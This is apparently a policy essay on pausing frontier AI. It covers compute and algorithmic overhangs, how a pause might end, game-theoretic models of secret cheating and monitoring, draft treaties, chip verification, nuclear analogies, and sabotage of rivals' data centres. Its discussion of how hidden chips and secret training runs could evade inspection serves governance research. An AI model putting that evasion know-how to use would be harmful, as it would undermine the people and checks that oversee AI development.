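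Battleships are another partial test, this time of a pause caused by a treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most new construction, and a later treaty extended the halt to the end of 1936. The great navies started building again almost at once. Japan's *Yamato*, finished in 1941, was the heaviest battleship ever built, about a third heavier than a class that Britain had designed in 1921 and dropped because of the treaty. Yet both designs had guns of about 18 inches. Construction surged after the pause, but the ships look more like a continuation of the old designs than a jump to what twenty more years of competition would have produced.

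### Whether chips would keep piling up

Heninger also doubts that computing power would grow as usual during a pause. Jet engines kept improving because air forces and airlines wanted them, and record-breaking cars did not affect that market. AI companies, by contrast, are among the main buyers of the most advanced chips. If they could not train larger models, they might buy fewer chips, which would leave chipmakers with less money and less reason to develop better ones.

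Over a short pause, chips would improve much less than the 16-fold figure suggests. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years but only about 1.7-fold in two. To get 16 times the computing power after two years, a developer would also have to spend about nine times as much on chips, and investors might not pay for that during a ban.

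They might pay if they expected the ban to end soon, or if the chips could serve customers in the meantime. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes letting companies keep their chips but limiting the share they use to make AI more capable. In its example, research on capabilities falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing, and the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. This would be much cheaper for the company than leaving chips idle, and so perhaps easier to agree on. But a pause that costs the industry less is also likely to leave a larger compute overhang, because it keeps up demand for chips, which companies could turn back to research when the limit ended.

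As part of a pause, governments could also limit the production of advanced chips or their sale to AI developers. Belrose thought this would be politically much harder than limiting training, because the same kinds of chips are used in consumer electronics and scientific computers. Limiting only the specialised chips in large data centres would affect fewer people, but it would still slow uses of AI that the pause was not meant to stop.

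### Why algorithms may matter more

Stopping chip production would not prevent an algorithmic overhang, which now looks like the larger of the two. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant, a little over half of the total gain. This means the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year. Over two years that is a factor of 36, four times the figure in the higher case above. The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because *k* is hard to measure, and ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year.

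Newer evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that recent growth in capability has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a cap at that level would not have stopped them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

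Whether better algorithms pile up depends on what the pause forbids. If it only limits the size of training runs, developers can use each new method as soon as they find it, in runs below the limit. AI then keeps improving during the pause, and less progress is left for a jump at the end. If the pause bans all training of frontier models, capability stays roughly where it is, but developers have two years of new methods to apply when it ends. A government that wants to avoid both continued improvement and a later jump has to slow research into new methods.

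Barnett thought this would be nearly impossible, because researchers can make progress with small experiments and share their ideas freely, so stopping them would take unprecedented surveillance. Recent proposals avoid some of this difficulty by limiting the computing power companies use for experiments without restricting ideas. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest which uses should count towards such a limit. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they treat activities that need little computing as negligible.

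The better people and AI assistants can make up for missing chips, the less such a limit would slow research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. If a company cut its research compute from 64 to 19 percent of a fixed total, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, and its labour stayed the same, progress would continue at about 58 percent of its former speed. Efficiency that would have grown 9 times in two years would grow about 3.6 times. The limit would more than halve the algorithmic backlog but not remove it, and AI assistants that became better at research would offset some of the effect.

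The gains from new algorithms may also depend on large training runs in a way that these estimates miss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of its measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If most algorithmic progress is like this, freezing the size of training runs should slow it too.

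That would be reassuring during a pause but less so at its end. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by only 1.1 times in a small training run but 4 times in one that is 100,000 times larger. Researchers limited to small runs would see only the modest gain, and the rest would appear once they could train at full scale. The backlog might then be larger than anyone had measured. But researchers often cannot tell which small gains will grow until they try them in larger runs, so they would probably need some time after the pause to identify them.

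### How a pause might end

Even a large backlog leads to a sudden jump only if the restrictions disappear quickly. Stein-Perlman lists several ways this could happen. The policy might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival country made an alarming advance. (Secret work during the pause could also produce a jump, without any change in the law.)

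Governments could instead lift the restrictions in stages. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on training compute that rises each time the parties meet a condition, such as experts agreeing that they understand the risks better. Suppose that after a two-year pause, developers have 16 times as much computing power as the cap allows, and their supply still doubles every six months. If the cap also doubled every six months, training runs would grow at their old pace without a jump, but developers would always have 16 times as much computing power as they were allowed to use. If the cap quadrupled every six months, it would catch up with the supply after two years.

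Belrose objected that a gradual exit cannot fully solve the problem, because the computing power developers may legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. This is true of the second schedule but not the first. The cap would also have to account for better algorithms. If the pause had banned all frontier training and algorithmic efficiency had increased ninefold, the first new model would be much stronger than its predecessors even under the old cap. A regulator could prevent this by starting the cap at a ninth of its old level.

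A regulator would have to know how much algorithms had improved, which is hard to measure without large training runs. Another approach is to limit a measure of the model itself. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Better chips and better algorithms would count towards the limit, since both reduce the loss. But Kaplan points out that the measure misses the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so that stage could still produce a jump.

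Keeping to a schedule for years may be harder than designing one. Finke found that the earlier treaties he examined mainly deal with a single country that wants to leave, and that none sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement. He proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it, and critics of a pause fear that kind of ending. Finke also notes that developers who were confident of a fixed expiry date could spend the last years preparing for it. Five years of growth at the rates of the lower case would make effective compute 243 times larger. The higher rates would make it about 250,000 times larger, though it is hard to believe that they would continue through such a long ban.

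Temporary bans often end slowly or not at all. In 1974 biologists agreed to halt some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The experiments resumed the following year under strict guidelines, which regulators later relaxed step by step. In 2011 Germany shut its older nuclear power stations for three months, and the shutdown became part of a permanent phase-out. These cases are evidence against a sudden jump, but the German one supports Barnett's fear that a pause would become permanent.

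Bostrom includes both dangers in a list of fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause could also come too early and discredit later ones, push research into military programmes or less careful countries, cause a recession, or lead governments to build an oppressive system of control. These risks depend heavily on the design of the pause, and they cannot simply be added together because they do not all apply to the same kind of pause. For example, an overhang is released only if the pause ends, and a government would have little time to build a police state during a brief one.

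### What the time would buy

The last premise compares the danger of a jump with what people could do during the pause. Suppose that AI safety research is *v* times as useful, month for month, when researchers can work with newer models. A two-year pause gives them 24 extra months with today's models. If developers then make up *R* months of progress at once, researchers lose *R* months that they would have spent with the models in between. The pause gains more than it loses when

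24 > *v* × *R*, or *v* < 24 / *R*.

In the higher case, *R* is 18 months, so the pause helps only if research with newer models is less than 1.3 times as useful. In the lower case, *R* is 8 months, and the pause helps unless research with newer models is more than 3 times as useful. If developers carry on from where they stopped, *R* is zero and the pause always helps. This calculation leaves out the harm that a sudden change might do to a society with no time to adjust, which counts against the pause. It also assumes that nobody would use the pause to prepare in other ways, such as by improving computer security or writing better laws.

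Belrose thought that *v* was high. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, and she thought their theories were of little use and sometimes misleading. She feared that a pause would bring back those conditions. Her worry was reasonable, but during a pause today researchers would have models far stronger than any that existed when she wrote, and they could run experiments that were impossible before 2020. They would eventually run out of useful things to learn from those models, so the second year of a pause would probably be worth less than the first.

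Bostrom also thinks timing matters more than length. He expects safety research to be most productive in the first weeks or months after developers have a system capable of full general intelligence, because they could then test the system itself and use it to help with the work. He expects safety progress to stay fast for about another year and then slow down. He advises developers to reach such a system quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At the rates of the higher case, a six-month pause would store up only a 3.5-fold increase in effective compute, worth less than five months of ordinary progress.

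These phases are assumptions, and Bostrom's models count only the interests of people alive today. On that view, delay does serious harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and he thinks advanced AI could prevent most of these deaths. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. The plan also requires developers to recognise the right moment and stop, even though competition would be most intense then. Bostrom notes that a leading company could pause alone only for as long as its lead lasted, which is now a few months at most.

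Other writers disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position. He would rather adjust the speed of development as the risks become clearer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right, a pause of a few months would solve little, and a long one would either need limits on chips and research as well as training, or have to be lifted very gradually.

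## Secret advances during an AI pause and the time left to answer them

A pause could also fail while still in force if one country secretly kept improving its AI after the other had stopped. The second country could restart its own programme in response, but only if it found out in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much time it would have and finds that this time shrinks as the pause goes on, even if nobody has cheated yet.

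### How the clock runs

In Gan's main example, two rival countries agree to pause for 36 months. The leader is six months ahead of the follower and has just built AI that can do the work of machine learning engineers. Both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

The follower can make progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that reach it from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress at first. If the follower cheats from the first day, it has less and less left to copy as it closes the gap, and must cover the last stretch mainly through its own slow research. It therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. Gan also gives a simpler formula, which treats research speeds as constant:

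catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is how many times faster diffusion is than the follower's own research at the start. If *δ* is 0.13 and *u* is 3.9, the follower catches up in about 12 months.

If the follower waits two years before cheating, its computing power will have grown 16-fold. Gan assumes research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research would be four times as fast, and it would catch up in 5.74 months. An outside observer would see the same gap between the two countries as on the first day. Gan counts the response window from the start of the cheating, so any time spent discovering it leaves less time to respond.

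Monitoring has to deter cheating without imposing burdens that either government would reject. In the example, each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if its own secret advance succeeds, and 1.0 if both race. If monitors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts development and the two race. Compared with complying, a government that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. As with a nuclear ban, the chance of catching it in time must be at least 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 percent, to deter cheating.

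Suppose monitors detect secret programmes at an average rate of *m* per month. Their chance of detecting one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 percent when *m* × *w* is 0.383. Monitoring costs each government 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. So *m* can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, and the window must be at least

0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

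| Month when the cheating starts | Months until the follower catches up | Cost of enough monitoring (limit 1.5) | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The time left to answer a secret advance falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than either government gains from the agreement.

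Making cheating unattractive on average is a low standard of deterrence. With just enough monitoring to meet it, about 68 percent of secret advances would still succeed. Even on the first day, monitoring at the highest cost either government would accept has only a 49 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. A government that saw being overtaken as a disaster might refuse to sign on those terms.

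### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 or later |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never holds |
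| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never holds |

With cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying at month 31.8, because after that the pause would end on schedule before a cheat could catch up. Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer and so more valuable. When Gan lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, the critical window shortens to 5.44 months.

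Near-equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research instead of diffusion, and closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. If the two start level, whichever side cheats is ahead at once, and the outcome depends on how large a lead it needs before the other can no longer respond. Cheaper monitoring matters most in these cases. Halving its cost reduces the critical window to 3.45 months, which is short enough to make an agreement with the 4.4-month follower possible.

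Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are based on rough estimates for the United States and China in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Gan also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm and that being overtaken is a strategic defeat. That last assumption matters a great deal, because if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months, the follower would pull ahead but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating would be decisive only if the follower could do something important with its temporary lead.

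The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, full-speed development is so risky that a leader who caught a rival cheating would at first prefer to continue the pause. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4.

The exact numbers of months are therefore not forecasts. The direction of the trend is more reliable, because a country that starts cheating later has more computing power to use. A pause that also froze the supply of computing power would remove that advantage, but governments would find that harder to agree on than a halt to training.

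### Two proposed agreements

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute believes that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction. The treaty could last for decades and measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

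| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s' worth of chips together | Allowed only at monitored sites |
| Research that advances frontier AI or undermines verification | Restricted |

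Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored group of this size could hardly break the training limit. But if better methods cut the computing needed by two thirds each year, then after four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 days. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

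The treaty's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would approve short-notice inspections. It would make its main decisions by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Blocking an inspection is harder under the chemical weapons ban, which requires three quarters of its council to stop one. But the draft treaty supports each country's own intelligence gathering, which would not need the other's consent.

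Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping AI chips could make breakout quick. If countries scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They would keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and rely on verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040*, relies more on openness. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips, and developers train models only in audited data centres. All AI research is public, and each side can destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses.

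Public research would leave less to hide and should make monitoring cheaper. But Plan A also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and in Gan's model, rivals that are closer together have less time to respond. Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation can last in Gan's main example. To last that long, the pause would need much cheaper monitoring or large gains from shared safety research.

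Secret projects could also read the published research. A defender of the plan says in a discussion of *additional research for plan a* that the plan therefore strictly limits improvements to algorithms and lets computing power grow instead, since chips are harder to copy. The median estimate in the same discussion is that a secret project might have chips equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection.

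Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls the plan half a deal because it explains how governments would monitor everyone's chips but has no real procedure for making decisions. Perkovich and Acton found the same gap in proposals for nuclear abolition, and better monitoring would not fill it.

### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: checking that monitored chips obey the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. At a declared data centre, inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also track new chips from the factory, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. If other checks failed, they could have the power cut off.

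Inspectors, cameras and satellites are available now, but the tools that would let data centres keep running under a pause are not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic in and out of a group of chips, but the device is still a schematic design. Larsen and Dean think their basic method for auditing how companies use computing power could not withstand determined cheating, though extra measures might limit the error to about 6 percent. The AI Futures Project says that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, conclude that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

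Hidden chips are the hardest problem. The research group Epoch AI searched public sources for large data centres and located sites containing about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million with no identified owner. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. One possible check is to time signals between a chip and trusted servers, which shows roughly where the chip is.

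Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size could hold about 600 times as many chips as the draft treaty allows outside monitoring. At half their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under two and a half days, and 10²⁶ in less than eight months. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A secret project would also need computing power for experiments, so it would take longer, but the final training run could fit inside the 12-month window at the start of Gan's pause.

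Research is even easier to hide than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or discourage violations, including rewards for whistle-blowers, interviews with researchers and AI systems that review companies' code, though some of the 28 are not ready to use.

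Whistle-blowers look promising as a way to expose secret projects while only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They would be less help if AI systems did most of the research, because a secret project would need fewer people who might report it. AI systems could help inspectors search code and records, but only at places the inspectors knew about.

Gan leaves out the political objections to intrusive inspections. They could expose military secrets or valuable models, and a government might refuse them even if they were cheap. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed only in the number of inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left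 out underground tests, the hardest kind to detect from abroad. An AI agreement might similarly cover only large data centres.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report calling for verifiable means to pause AI development. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers were asking the government to prepare for a slowdown, which makes sense when so many of the tools are unfinished.

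Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in two essays that autumn. The first, in September, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed it. The second, in November, proposed American laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

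David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The risk is real, especially for rules that depend on an assessor's judgement. The AI Futures Project says governments could also abuse risk assessments, by using them to punish a company they disliked. It thinks limits on how companies divide their computing power would be harder to abuse, because they would apply equally to every frontier company.

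Another objection is that American restraint would let China win. The AI Futures Project replies that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, and that the United States could speed up again if necessary. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies less to copy.

Gan's simulations support this reply for some policies but not for others. Gan starts from a scenario in which a full-speed race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and assumes that the danger ends once either country safely completes the most advanced AI in the model. A 12-month American pause spent on safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe to 29 percent. Amodei's wait of two or three months would presumably have a smaller effect. But making companies use older models for AI research raises the chance to 87 percent if China keeps racing, because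 the delay comes late, when China can catch up and its AI is very powerful and less safe. A 12-month pause by both countries reduces the chance to 27 percent, only slightly lower than an American pause does, but they could pause for 36 months and reduce it to 2.3 percent if neither cheated.

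## Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Several people who wrote about rebuilding nuclear weapons have since turned to AI. Christopher Ford co-wrote *Thinking about Strategy in an Artificial Superintelligence Arms Race* (Ford and Wiener, 2025). Michael Mazarr, who developed the idea of virtual arsenals, now writes about how AI powers could avoid war. Tristan Volpe, who looked for the "sweet spot" of nuclear capacity, argues that nuclear-style inspections would not work for AI. The table compares Schelling's premises with the matching claims about pausing AI, and adds one claim with no nuclear version.

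| Step in the argument | Nuclear abolition | AI pause | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capacity survives the ban | Specialists, plants and material remain, though skills fade | Chips and methods remain, and may improve | Yes, more strongly |
| Each side must guess at the other's hidden progress | Above all in a war or crisis | For as long as the pause lasts | Yes |
| Whoever finishes first gains a decisive advantage | A few bombs against none | A lead of months over rivals that may have nuclear weapons | Disputed |
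| Governments race, and may strike first | They attack rebuilding sites | They sabotage data centres | Partly |
| The result is worse than having no ban | Deterrence has a record of many decades | Unpaused development has no such record | Poorly |
| Harm follows even if nobody cheats | No | Yes, if AI jumps ahead when the pause ends | No nuclear version |

### What carries over

A ban on nuclear weapons and a pause on AI would both leave in place the knowledge needed to resume and a civil industry that maintains the means to do so. Civil and banned uses overlap more in AI. A power reactor cannot make a bomb without other plants and months of work, but many of the chips that now run AI models for customers could quickly be switched to help train a new one.

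Governments would also have to guess at a rival's hidden progress. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). DeepSeek publishes its models, so a project that was trying to hide would probably be harder to follow. The same article warns that a government watching chips and data centres might think a race had started when a rival was only buying chips for a national cloud service, or might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips.

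### Counting chips and counting plutonium

Specialised chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, because they are hard to make and possible to count.

| | Fissile material | Frontier AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | About 1,800 tonnes | About 20 million chips |
| Who made it | Governments, often decades ago and with incomplete records | A few companies, mostly in recent years |
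| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, by the IAEA's figure | Perhaps 10,000 chips, and fewer as methods improve |
| How long it stays useful | Thousands of years | Some years |
| Signs that give it away | Few while it is in storage | Heavy use of electricity when it runs |

Inspectors could at first tolerate a larger percentage error in counting chips than in counting fissile material. One significant quantity is less than 0.002 percent of the world's military fissile material, while 10,000 chips are about 0.05 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. But chips are currently less well accounted for. Epoch AI could not identify the owners of about 22 percent of frontier AI chips, whereas the American inventory difference for plutonium is about 2 percent of all the plutonium the country acquired. Epoch used public sources, so a treaty that opened manufacturers' sales records would probably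 close much of the gap.

It would be harder to decide how many missing chips matter than how much missing plutonium does. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink like this. But a hidden chip has to run to be useful and will eventually be obsolete, while plutonium in Schelling's freezer would remain usable.

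*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest systems for checking civilian nuclear material, missile limits and test bans. Weaker systems did fail, such as the IAEA's earlier inspections, which concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. In every case, though, the state gave up its weapons programme, or others discovered it, before the state had a bomb. Baker concludes that governments could check large-scale AI training about as well as they check nuclear activity, if engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the owners' data. A rough calculation suggests that AI inspections would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear material.

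This record is encouraging but limited. Nobody knows how many violations inspectors missed, and a state that wants to cheat can refuse the IAEA's stronger inspections, which are voluntary. Inspectors under these systems also never had to prove that a country had no nuclear weapons left.

Baker also found that every strong system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. Baker therefore wants governments to set up a modest system for AI early and expand it later. This is good advice, but AI may allow less time for correcting mistakes. The IAEA adopted its stronger inspections in 1997, six years after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret programme, and an AI pause might be over in that time.

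In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call proposals for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on nuclear inspections, fundamentally flawed. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, so an inspector who visits a power station learns little about the country's army. AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who could confirm that a model had no military use might also learn its owner's industrial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe think no great power would accept this, and they call the problem the "dead zone" for arms control. They would rather have the leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for example by requiring the two to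 run on different hardware.

Baker and the two critics are partly talking about different tasks. If the privacy-preserving methods work, inspectors could count chips and check the size of training runs without knowing what a model is for. The objection is strong for research on algorithms, which would be much harder to check and which a pause would also have to limit to avoid an algorithmic overhang. It would also apply to nuclear abolition more than Vaynman and Volpe's example suggests, because inspectors in a world without nuclear weapons would have to visit former weapons plants and military bases as well as power stations.

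### Capacity that grows

Ford lists the slow decay of skills and programmes as one of the problems with keeping the capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons. An AI developer's capacity would instead grow during a pause. After two years it might have 16 times as much computing power as before, and better methods for using it. Nuclear inspection would be hardest soon after the last warhead was gone, when states were best able to rebuild, while AI inspection would get harder each year.

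Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run a dangerous system. Counting chips in data centres would then be pointless. But hardware progress depends partly on policy, since governments could restrict chip production as well as training. Heninger's study of past technologies also gives reason to doubt that investment would continue as usual. Nuclear capacity can also grow. Enrichment plants have become far more efficient since the 1940s, and a country that expands its nuclear power industry gains people and equipment that could help it build weapons.

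### A short lead over an armed rival

The first state to rebuild nuclear weapons after abolition would face rivals that had none, but the winner of an AI race would face rivals whose nuclear weapons could still destroy its cities. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that this would be true even if the winner had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. A successful first strike would have to find and destroy nearly every enemy nuclear weapon, and the attacker could not rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or cut its command systems off from outside networks.

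If Fearon is right, a lead in AI would not let one great power safely invade another. It could still bring wealth, better conventional weapons or an advantage in espionage, which nuclear weapons don't prevent. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, adds that a government might attack if it wrongly believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. He therefore advises Washington not to oversell what AGI could do in war.

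Mazarr expects AI to improve in many small steps, and unevenly across fields. Even a brilliant discovery would take time to test and manufacture. On this view, there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. This is a reasonable reply to fears about an ordinary race, but a weaker reply to the overhang argument that a pause would replace many small steps with a large one.

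### Sabotage of a rival's AI

In the 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage rivals' attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people in nearly every field. A great power that saw a rival getting close would try to stop the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling training runs and, if that failed, by bombing data centres. Because each power would expect this, none would try for a monopoly. The three called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

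Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which worked because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to be constantly ready to strike first, so it looks more like the race to rebuild that Schelling feared than the deterrence he preferred.

Mazarr also doubts the threat is believable. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know when its rival had gone too far. Data centres can also replace one another, like the twelve sites in the worked example of a rebuilding race. Advanced chip factories are scarcer and harder to replace, but destroying them would not affect chips already in use. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared that governments watching each other for signs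 of a breakthrough would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Sabotage could still be worth trying if the goal were only to cause a delay. The June 2025 strikes on Iran added about six months to the time it would need to build a bomb, and a country's entire lead in AI could be that short. Secret attacks would also carry less risk of war than bombing. Mueller points out that governments find them harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Limited sabotage is therefore a more plausible danger than an open attack on dozens of data centres.

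An agreed pause would help with one of these problems. Any training run above the permitted size would be a violation, so nobody would have to judge how close it came to superintelligence. Hidden progress in algorithms would still be hard to judge, and AI Frontiers describes how it could start a spiral in which each side attacks because it thinks the other is about to.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while making their data centres and the rest of society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also take resilience as the main lesson of the Cold War. Resilience should reduce the temptation to strike, as survivable missiles did. But well-protected data centres would also make it harder to stop a country that broke a pause. In Mueller's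 words, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put more weight on vulnerability, and suggest building data centres in remote places where a rival could destroy them without killing civilians.

### Building something nobody has built before

A state that rebuilt a nuclear weapon would know what it was getting, but a developer that resumed work after a pause would be building a system more capable than any yet studied, and might not be able to control it. This should make some governments less eager to cheat on a pause. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers, end in loss of control of the AI, or give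 a few people so much power that democracy would not survive.

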